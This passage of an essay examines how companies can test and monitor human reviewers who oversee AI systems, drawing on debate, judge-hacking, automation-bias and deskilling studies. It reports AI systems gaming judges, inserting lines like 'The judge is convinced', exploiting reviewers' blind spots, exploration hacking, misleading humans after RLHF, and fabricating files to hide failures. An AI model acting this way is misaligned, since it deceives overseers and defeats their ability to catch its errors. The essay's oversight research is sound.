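Debate corrected many more people than it misled. Most of the gain came from people who began with the wrong general belief, though more than half of them still chose the wrong statement at the end. With the single adviser, about 43% of people switched, against 25% with debate, but roughly as many switched to the wrong statement as to the right one. The single adviser also raised average confidence from 57% to 73%, more than debate did. People who started out less confident gained slightly more from debate, but the difference could be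 due to chance.

The groups were small, with only 92 people judging the debates on their own, so the true accuracy after debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. The debate group also happened to start below 50%, which left it more room to improve. The evidence that debate changes minds in the right direction is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular level of accuracy.

The best result came from combining judgments. The researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Groups in which most members held the wrong general belief still reached only 44%, as expected when members share an error. When groups discussed the question after the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62% while their confidence rose.

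### From testing a method to testing a person

All of these experiments measure whether a method helps people on average, but a company that wants to certify a reviewer needs to know how often that particular reviewer is wrong. The averages are also low for the running example, whose targets require a sensitivity (d′) of 2.93. Someone who is right 57.6% of the time on both true and false claims has a d′ of about 0.4, and even the 88% that Khan and colleagues measured corresponds to only 2.35.

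An individual judge may do much better than average. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the top half of judges were right in at least 90% of debates between people. But each judge saw few debates, and some will have been lucky. Khan and colleagues gave each judge 47 questions, spread over several protocols. A judge who got all 47 right could still have a true error rate of 6.2%. Carro and colleagues took one judgment from each person, which suits a comparison of methods but reveals almost nothing about any one participant.

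To test one person, the company has to have her do many complete reviews. In each, she reads the AI system's report, questions it, carries out her checks and decides, just as she would at work. This measures her false-acceptance and false-rejection rates directly, so the company doesn't need to estimate execution reliability or how often a correct check exposes a false claim. The same binomial bounds as before give the number of reviews needed. The last column is for a candidate who approves 1% of wrong reports and rejects 2% of right ones.

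| Mistakes allowed on each kind | Wrong reports | Right reports | Working days, at eight reports a day | Chance that the good candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 | 11 | 31% |
| 1 | 93 | 46 | 18 | 58% |
| 2 | 124 | 61 | 24 | 76% |

This test takes more resources, so it belongs after the tests that need fewer. The separate bound for wrong reports is the most important part. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, people scored 71% overall but got only 37.5% right where the model was wrong.

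If 10% of reports are wrong at work, a test with the same proportion needs 590 reports, or about 74 working days, to include 59 wrong ones. A test with a higher proportion would be shorter, but the candidate may notice how many reports are wrong and become more suspicious than she would be on the job. The company can at least avoid telling her the proportion, and it should treat a pass as provisional until it has seen her results in ordinary work.

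She also needs enough cases where her first impression is wrong. If she suspects a program from the start and then rejects the report, this doesn't show that she can resist a persuasive argument. The company can ask for her first impression of each program before she sees the AI system's report. It can then keep adding cases until she has judged 59 wrong reports on programs she first thought were sound, and apply the 5% limit to those. If her first impression is right for half of the flawed programs, that takes about 118 wrong reports in total. Writing down a first impression may make her more careful, so if she does it in the test, she should do it at work too.

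The rules of the known-answer test, such as independent cases and supervision, apply here too. In the experiments with hidden stories, no judge answered two questions about the same story, because what they learned from the first could have revealed the answer to the second. In the second study in *Confirmation bias*, which allowed substitutions, at least one participant had someone else do the job.

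The baselines help the company understand what a pass depends on, though it doesn't need them to calculate the two error bounds. If the reviewer catches wrong reports mainly because she knows a type of database better than the AI system does, her certificate is sound for now but could become worthless with the next version of the system. Her first impressions are the baseline for the overseer alone. To find out whether the full protocol is worth the extra effort, the company needs another set of cases, one in which she only questions an AI adviser.

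When the reviewer fails, the company should sort her mistakes by cause. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* did this for wrong verdicts, allowing more than one cause per debate. In 38% of the wrong verdicts on debates between people, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% she had stopped after a single round. A company can train people to read more carefully, or require at least two rounds. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which training the judge would not fix. All of these mistakes count against the certificate, since a flawed program is released whatever the cause, but the company may have to repair the protocol before it looks for another reviewer.

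### Why an AI model can't take the test for her

AI judges are much cheaper than human ones. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments from AI models, about 150 times as many as they collected from people. It would be convenient to let a model judge thousands of reviews and apply the result to the human reviewer, perhaps with a correction for the difference in ability between the two.

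Such a correction would have to assume that people and models respond to a protocol in the same way. To imitate people's initial beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the correct or the wrong general belief. This table shows how accuracy then changed, in percentage points.

| | People | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, wrong general belief | +24 | −5 |
| Debate, correct general belief | +9 | +2 |
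| Single adviser, wrong general belief | −3 | +10 |
| Single adviser, correct general belief | −2 | −17 |

Among judges with a wrong belief, debate helped people, while the single adviser helped Claude. Confidence also rose in people and fell in Claude. Several of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, but a company that chose its protocol from Claude's results would probably choose the wrong one for people with a wrong belief.

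Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which told the model to answer as if it held mistaken beliefs although it had already learned most of the facts, whereas the people really were mistaken. Without those instructions, Claude's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debate, which could be chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A company that used these models to predict its reviewer's performance would therefore get a different forecast from each one.

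In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the protocols ranked in the same order by accuracy for human and AI judges. AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without help. But their accuracy was far from that of people, particularly with consultancy, where people were right 78% of the time. Judges in this experiment lacked information that only the debaters could provide, which may be why debate helped both people and models.

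Model judges are still useful for finding faults in a protocol before people spend weeks on it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of verifying them.

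Elasky and colleagues propose checking both conditions before anyone relies on such a protocol. This is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs, but the same checks make sense for a human reviewer. The company can measure whether its AI critic catches errors that she misses, and use recordings of her trial to see whether she looks up the lines of code the critic points to. It has to make the second measurement on her, because another judge's habits don't predict hers.

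### Whether a pass carries over to a stronger AI system

These experiments test a narrow gap between judge and debater. The judge hasn't read the story, but she can understand any passage from it that a debater shows her. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may also reason better than their judges, and that they tested models trained to be honest. A reviewer who passes a test in which the AI system only knows more than she does could still fail when its arguments are too complex for her to follow.

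Some evidence on stronger systems is encouraging for debate. When skilled people replaced GPT-4 as debaters, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84%. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges also became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. With a single adviser instead of debaters, accuracy fell from 80% to 74% when skilled people replaced GPT-4, and AI judges became less accurate as AI advisers became more persuasive.

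This trend should worry the software company, because its reviewer deals with a single AI system that defends its own report. Her protocol resembles consultancy, except that the system is usually right. If the trend holds for her, her false-acceptance rate will rise with each better version of the system, even if her skill stays the same. Catching the system in contradictions, which worked for many people in *Confirmation bias*, will also become less useful as systems become more consistent.

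Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large, though they didn't vary the gap themselves. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Engels and others in which the overseer's success rate fell in all four oversight games studied, including debate, as the overseen system grew stronger.

A company can look for this decline in its own reviewer by repeating her trial with a series of AI systems, from an old, weak one to the strongest it has. With 59 wrong reports for each system, it would almost certainly notice if her false-acceptance rate rose from 1% to 10%, but it might miss a rise from 1% to 4%. If the rate climbs from one system to the next, the company shouldn't expect her to meet the standard with a later one. A flat trend is more encouraging, but it doesn't justify extending her certificate to a system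 she hasn't faced, because her performance could drop suddenly once she can no longer follow the arguments.

Trials also become harder to score as AI systems improve, because the design needs experts who know more than the system, and some fields may soon have none. Even then, the company can use cases whose answers it knows because of how it made them, such as programs with planted flaws or documents that it hides from the reviewer.

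## Testing on the questions an AI would choose, not only on ordinary ones

Engineers choose the flaws planted in the reviewer's test, but at work most of what she sees comes from the AI system, which writes the repairs, the report and the answers to her questions. If its training rewarded it for getting reports approved, it may have learned to produce the material she misjudges. Her error rate could then be many times higher than in the test, even though she is as skilled and careful as before.

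### Which questions the error rate refers to

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) formalizes the assumption of human competence as the overseer being wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question turns up. Nobody has to know which questions she gets wrong.

The assumption is incomplete until we specify the distribution μ. It could be a *natural distribution*, such as the mix of questions that people ordinarily receive, or the *induced distribution*, the mix that reaches the overseer once the AI systems have learned to play the protocol well. Irving warns that these can be very different, because trained debaters might concentrate their questions in the small part of the natural distribution where people are wrong.

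Suppose the software reviewer always botches checks on one unusual way of passing permissions between programs, and never botches anything else. If such checks make up 1% of ordinary work, her error rate there is 1%, well within the permitted 2.1%. Now suppose the AI system starts building its repairs around these permissions, so that half of the checks that reach her concern them. Her error rate becomes

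0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50%.

If the checks she botches always pass, the limit on false acceptance over five checks rises from 3.3% to about 24%. A test on ordinary checks wouldn't have prevented this. A random set of 143 would leave out the unusual permissions about 24% of the time, and she would then get a perfect score. A longer test that allows a few mistakes would pass her more often, since she meets the standard on ordinary checks.

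The company draws each check at random from a fixed list, so the AI system can't choose the requirement. But the system still chooses the code and the wording that she has to judge. Debaters often have more freedom. When a debate breaks a question into smaller ones, a dishonest debater can split an easy question in a way that leaves its opponent with problems too hard to solve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol to avoid this.

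### Letting the opposing debater overrule some answers

Irving proposes a rule that would let a debate tolerate a limited share of human errors. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a class of questions and replace the human's answers to them with any answers he likes, as long as the class makes up at most a fraction ε of μ.

If the overseer's mistakes stay within ε, Bob could choose exactly the questions the overseer gets wrong and put in the right answers, so Alice can't rely on those mistakes to win. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors in any class of questions within ε. A case for a program's safety would fail if it depended on a single answer about unusual permissions, because Bob could reverse that answer. A case with several independent lines of support could survive if ε is too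 small for Bob to undermine them all.

The proposal is incomplete. Irving doesn't know what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do. Bob's choice is also too large to write down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy, separately for each question, whether to overrule the human. One could then sample from μ to check whether the copy overrules too often. But Bob would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that. Whichever distribution one picks, one also still has to assume that the human errs on no more than ε of it.

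Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions that matter have no known answers. Irving replied that in some cases a larger team with more expertise and time can produce better answers. Comparing the overseer with that team gives some information about ε, but only if μ is known, which is hard. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could increase ε until the protocol starts to hinder useful work, then reduce it a little. He concedes that this "isn't amazing". This method measures how much error the protocol can tolerate, which may be less than the overseer's actual error, so it can't support a certificate.

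Wei Dai also doubted that many true statements have arguments robust enough to survive the rule. The human answers relevant to a given question may be a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob could overrule every one of them and defeat Alice even when she is right. Irving's replies don't address this.

The software company has no opposing debater, so it can't adopt the rule as it stands. But Irving also points out that the induced distribution is always available, because anyone can observe it in the behaviour of the trained systems. So the company can record what its AI system sends to the reviewer and test her on that.

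### How far presentation moves a verdict

An AI system can also change how it presents its case without changing the question. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories whose culprits were known. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, such as a tendency to trust technical-sounding language. The side accusing the culprit used such a style as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and received a small bonus if they named the culprit.

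The slant shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four kinds of slant had estimated effects between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The study is therefore good evidence that presentation can sway human judges, but it provides little evidence about which techniques do so.

The size of the effect depends on the setting. Most people found these mysteries difficult, and undecided people are easier to sway. Near an even split, a shift of 8.6 points multiplies the odds of a verdict by about 1.4. If a slant had the same effect on the odds for a reviewer who approves 5% of wrong reports, her rate would rise to about 7%. That would break the company's guarantee, though the increase is much smaller than in the permissions example. However, Liu and colleagues told the debaters which techniques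 to use and didn't tailor those techniques to each judge. A system trained on a reviewer's own verdicts might sway her more.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was slanted. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising a slant may lead people to discount the argument, but the slanted side was telling the truth in half of the slanted debates, so discounting it isn't the same as judging well. A reviewer who learns to distrust polished writing could reject correct reports.

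Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order seems to have had a larger effect than the slant. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were easier. A company can avoid this problem by randomising the order in which overseers see competing arguments.

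### Judge hacking and juries

*Judge hacking* means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and it calls urgently for solutions.

A *recursive debate* repeatedly divides a question into smaller ones until a human can answer what is left. In the talk abstract *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) explains that debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. If the whole argument depends on the last small question, a judge who is right about almost everything can still give the wrong verdict, because a dishonest debater can choose the one question she would get wrong. This kind of manoeuvre has worked in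 experiments with humans. AISI's research agenda cites trials at OpenAI in which malicious debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

Voudouris proposes *debate-by-jury* as a partial remedy. If three jurors each misjudge 1% of questions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only on questions that at least two of them misjudge, which is about 0.03% of questions, or one in 3,400. The jury makes these questions much rarer, but a debater that can find them and steer every argument to them will still win every time.

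Voudouris also warns that a jury can amplify errors its members share, because voting raises the error rate on cases where each juror is wrong more often than right. The formula for correlated panels describes how shared difficulty affects a jury on a fixed mix of cases, but an AI system that targets the jurors' shared weakness makes those cases more common.

Experiments with AI jurors illustrate the value of diversity. Carro and colleagues gave the jurors correct or mistaken background beliefs, showed them a debate and then let them discuss it. In juries of seven copies of one model, jurors who disagreed with the majority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In juries of mixed models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured the truth. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% during discussion in the mixed juries. It fell from 51% to 48% in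 the juries of identical copies, which could be chance.

The mixed jurors also had different simulated personalities, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Human jurors may also behave differently. A company that uses a jury should still choose people with different training and collect their votes before any discussion. In three-member juries of identical AI models, requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%.

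### How a filter changes the error rate

The mix of cases can change without any attempt to mislead. AISI expects future safety systems to use automatic filters first and to ask a human to confirm any costly action. The software company might likewise use a program to reject reports with obvious faults, so that its reviewer has time for the rest. Here is what could happen to the 100 wrong reports in a batch of 1,000:

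| | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an obvious flaw that reach her (she approves 1%) | 80 | 5 |
| Reports with a subtle flaw that reach her (she approves 21%) | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong reports she approves, on average | 5 | 4.25 |
| Her false-acceptance rate | 5% | 17% |

Her rate more than triples, although she judges each kind of report as she did before. The filter does slightly reduce the number of flawed programs the company releases. But if the company calculated its guarantee by multiplying the number of wrong reports that reach her by her old rate of 5%, it would expect about one flawed program to get through instead of four. If the filter can also approve reports by itself, her certificate doesn't cover those reports.

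Courts have a similar problem, because people tend to settle clear cases before trial. *The Judging Game*, an article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, points out that under some conditions, a competent and mostly impartial judge's decisions on the remaining cases can look like coin tosses or political bias. An overseer may therefore be competent despite a poor record on filtered cases, and a good record on ordinary cases doesn't prove that she can handle filtered ones.

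AISI notes that a human auditor may see work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for rare failures. A filter that sends mostly suspicious cases might instead make the auditor too ready to reject.

The filter may itself change as the AI system improves. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model one AI system that solves problems and another, the auditor, that decides which answers to send for a fuller examination. Training rewards the auditor for catching wrong answers and charges it for each audit and each false alarm. It then pays to flag an answer only if the chance that it is wrong is greater than

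(cost of an audit + cost of a false alarm) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

With a reward of 10, a false-alarm penalty of 1 and an audit penalty of 0.1, the threshold is 1.1/11, or 10%. Once fewer than one answer in ten is wrong, training teaches the auditor to stop flagging. Wrong answers then go unpunished, so the solver again has an incentive to produce them. Fewer alarms could therefore mean either that the company's AI system had improved or that its filter had stopped flagging wrong answers.

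### When the AI system keeps learning

Training an AI system on a judge's verdicts moves its answers towards whatever that judge approves. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes experiments with AI judges on mathematics problems whose answers the researchers knew. A single AI system trained to please the judge learned to do so without solving the problems. It impersonated others and inserted comments such as "The judge is convinced".

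Training with debate reduced this behaviour, but the judge still got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones during training. A weakened judge, used with debaters who had an extra rebuttal, started out worse at this and declined at about the same rate. For either judge, an accuracy score from the start of training would have been out of date by the end.

The decline can be almost total. In one run in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the AI judge accepted 99.97% of the complete wrong answers between training steps 101 and 150. It also accepted 97% of the wrong answers that were cut off by the length limit. A person would probably notice an unfinished answer. But when human judges can't supply enough verdicts, a developer may train an AI model to imitate them, and the system can then exploit that model, however competent the human judges were.

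### Building the test

The software company should begin by running the full protocol with its current AI system and filter, and logging everything that reaches the reviewer, including the length of the answers and the time of day. It then draws cases at random from the log. Specialists who don't know her verdicts establish the right answers, with as much time as they need. This measures her error rate on the cases that the system and filter were sending her at the time.

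If an overseer has already judged the logged cases at work, the company can score those verdicts directly. A new candidate has to judge replays of the cases, in which the AI system can't respond to her questions. Her test should therefore include some live sessions, with programs whose flaws the company knows.

A random sample contains few of the tactics an AI system has only just discovered, so the company should add cases designed to mislead the reviewer. It can instruct the AI system to defend false reports, or pay a team for every mistake the reviewer makes. Testing several versions of each case on other judges helps to find the most misleading ones. Liu and colleagues, for example, kept a slanted debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the slanted side and none away from it. The company should also present some correct reports in the same misleading style, so that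 a reviewer can't pass by rejecting everything written that way.

It should then report each category separately, as in these invented results for wrong reports:

| Source of the wrong reports | Judged | Approved by mistake | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the logs | 93 | 0 | 3.2% |
| Longest answers in the logs | 93 | 1 | 5.0% |
| Written to mislead her | 93 | 6 | 12.3% |
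| All categories together | 279 | 7 | 4.7% |

The combined bound is below the company's 5% limit, but it applies only to a workload with equal numbers from each category. An AI system that can choose what to send will choose the category where she does worst. If the company can't prevent that, it should use the 12.3% and fail her, or change the protocol so that misleading answers are less effective.

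The company should define the categories before the test and include the kinds of cases that usually cause trouble. Laddha and colleagues found that when the best AI judges rejected correct solutions, the mistakes clustered in general reasoning and in advanced mathematics, where a solution might use unusual notation. If the results suggest a weak spot the company didn't anticipate, it should check with new cases, since a few mistakes can cluster by chance.

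As with separate tests for the two kinds of error, requiring a pass in every category makes the test harder for good reviewers to pass, but no easier for weak ones. Someone who approves 1% of wrong reports in each of six categories would pass all six only about 44% of the time, even if each category contains 124 wrong reports and allows two mistakes. A few broad categories are therefore more practical than many narrow ones.

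The company has to repeat the test when the AI system or the filter changes, or when it trains the system further on the reviewer's verdicts. If an AI critic helps the reviewer, the company should also recheck how good the critic is and how she uses it, as *When does debate help a weak judge?* advises for any new kind of material. Her earlier pass may have depended on a critic that could detect the old system's mistakes.

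### What a pass leaves unproved

An overseer can get a perfect result on this test and still have a weak spot that is missing from both the logs and the test writers' questions. After 3,000 random cases without a mistake, the upper bound on her error rate is still about 0.1%. If her remaining errors all concern one kind of case, an AI system that discovers this can send her only cases of that kind. Dividing the test into categories helps only if one of them isolates that kind of case. Carro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their experiments. They assigned fixed statements to the debaters, so they measured average performance, not performance on the worst claims an adversary could find.

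The AI system might also avoid its most effective tactics while the company is collecting cases. Buhl and colleagues list a related problem, *exploration hacking*, among the major gaps in their safety case. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids trying certain behaviours during training, so that training can't correct them. A log can't contain a tactic the system hasn't used yet, and a team of people may not think of everything a more capable system would.

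Cases from the logs also can't reveal mistakes that the specialists share with the reviewer. If they all accept an argument that a flawed program is sound, the answer key will record her approval as correct.

So no sample of cases can establish a bound that holds after every dialogue history. The company still needs its fixed list of checks and its limits on the AI system's answers, because they leave the system fewer ways to reach a weak spot that no test has found.

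## How oversight fails unnoticed, and how to catch it

Suppose the software company has certified its reviewer and put her to work. The AI system has improved, so only 20 of its next 1,000 claims are false. Each claim must still pass five checks. A correct check exposes a false claim half the time, and a botched check always lets the claim pass. The table compares the reviewer when her execution reliability c is at the required 0.979 with the same reviewer after c has fallen to 0.6.

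| | c = 0.979 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted, out of 980 | 980 | 980 |
| False claims accepted, out of 20 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Share of all claims accepted | 98.07% | 98.34% |
| Claims rejected | 19.3 | 16.6 |

After the decline, almost five times as many flawed programs reach customers. But the company doesn't know which claims are false, so it sees only the last two rows. Total acceptance has risen by about 0.3 percentage points. Rejections have fallen from about 19 to 17, but they vary by about four between batches by chance. The company might welcome the fall, because a competent reviewer would also reject about 17 claims if the AI system had made only 17 false ones.

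Nobody complains either, because she hasn't refused any true claims. At eight reports a day, these 1,000 reviews take about half a year, and the company couldn't tell from its ordinary records that her work had changed.

### When flaws become rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first visual search experiment on this, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%.

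*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but rarity had no reliable effect on their sensitivity (d′). The evidence professionals required shifted about as much as it did for novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published average shift may be too high, though its direction is consistent.

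A shift like this could make a good reviewer approve many more wrong reports without any loss of skill. If a reviewer who just meets the company's targets keeps the same d′ but becomes so lenient that she rejects only 1% of right reports, she will approve about 27% of wrong ones instead of 5%. The engineers would probably be pleased that she rejects fewer right reports.

Adding reviewers may not help, because they are all more likely to miss problems when problems are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. The majority verdict of seven students missed even more, as one would expect when most individuals are wrong.

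The reviewer was tested on cases with a far higher share of wrong reports than she sees in her actual work, so her results may overstate how many she will catch after weeks without seeing one.

### Trust, effort and tiredness

The trial of the whole protocol measured how much the reviewer deferred to the AI system at the time. She may trust it more after months in which nearly all of its reports were right. Medical experiments show how much damage wrong advice can do.

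In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while the figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a situation closer to the software reviewer's, in which the AI system wrongly cleared cancers. The radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. An AI system that reports "no serious flaw remains" may likewise discourage the reviewer from looking in the right place.

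Experience sometimes gives more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI system had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI system but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without it. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so a company shouldn't assume that its senior staff are immune to automation bias.

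An overseer's error rate can look reassuringly low when it includes cases where the error couldn't occur. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure didn't make such mistakes more frequent, though it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

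People also defer because disagreeing takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct an error when the correction took extra effort. If the software reviewer can approve a report with one click but has to write a page to reject it, the company is encouraging her to approve.

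Tiredness adds to this. Anthropic's testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. The limit of eight reports a day protects the reviewer only if managers don't raise it when a backlog builds up.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on AI may also lose the ability to judge without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out such growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

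The study wasn't randomised. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients in the two periods differed and that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The researchers adjusted for some patient differences, but others may remain. They also had too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately.

In a 2025 letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggested that doctors who have an AI tool may move their attention to other parts of the examination. They considered this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommended measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. Replying to the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors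 described their own study as meant to generate hypotheses.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

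| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six doctors found growths less often than before, and five found them more often. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

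Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may therefore disappear once people work without AI again. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a third study, also describes the results as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the third study ran for three years, so doctors may have improved simply through practice. The software reviewer works with AI output every day, so her situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

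Randomised experiments show that using AI can worsen people's unaided performance on simpler tasks in the short term. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let a random half use an AI assistant, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 57% and the others 74%. The method of excluding weak participants probably exaggerated this gap. In a second experiment with 585 people, which corrected the problem, the figures were 71% and 77%.

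The group without AI had practised on every earlier problem, so part of the gap may reflect missed practice rather than lost skill. People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused this difference. The difference is still a reason to prefer an aid that points the reviewer to relevant code over one that proposes a verdict.

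### Overseeing agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these causes reinforce one another when people oversee AI agents. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than an overseer can follow, and keeps interrupting her for permission to continue. Because she also has her own work to finish, she starts approving requests without reading them closely. She also gets less practice at the underlying task, so she is badly prepared to notice when the agent makes a rare and serious mistake.

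The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while its plan is still unfolding.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiment. Given the Norwegian results, the evidence on attention supports their argument better than the evidence on skill does. The argument also applies more strongly to a programmer who supervises her own coding agent than to the software reviewer, who doesn't benefit from the approval. They recommend this separation of roles, along with enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Breaks and rotation don't depend on a tired person noticing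 that she is tired.

### Training on the reviewer's approval

If the company trains its AI system on the reviewer's verdicts, a small weakness in her reviewing can become a large one. Suppose she never notices one class of flaw, and 2 of the 20 false claims involve it. She approves those 2 and, on average, 0.6 of the other 18. Each rejection trains the system away from whatever produced the rejected claim. The system may then make fewer mistakes, or it may make mistakes that she doesn't notice. Suppose that after training, 20 claims in 1,000 are still false, but 15 of them now involve the class she misses.

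She then accepts 99.5% of all claims instead of 98.3%, and rejects about 5 instead of 17. The training looks like a success, even though the AI system is no more accurate than before and she now accepts about 15 false claims instead of 2.6.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this effect with people. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers used a standard version of it and did not train the models to mislead. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's false-acceptance rate rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. The models are now old and the time limits were tight, so the sizes of these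 effects may not carry over to current systems and professional reviewers.

Later work has found the same problem in models trained to please AI judges. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or by replacing sources they couldn't reach with others. They also cite findings that people prefer models that flatter them. If a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, training on her approvals will produce smoother reports that are even harder to question.

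A model can also inherit an overseer's mistakes without learning to exploit them. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on crowds' labels for blood cells. In one condition, the crowd labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and the classifiers trained on them missed 24%.

The company can avoid most of this risk by keeping the reviewer's verdicts out of training. If it needs them for training, it should withhold each month's verdicts until she has passed that month's monitoring. It should also have someone with different expertise examine a sample of the reports she approved, because monitoring can't reveal a class of flaw that nobody has thought to include in it.

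### Planting known flaws in ordinary work

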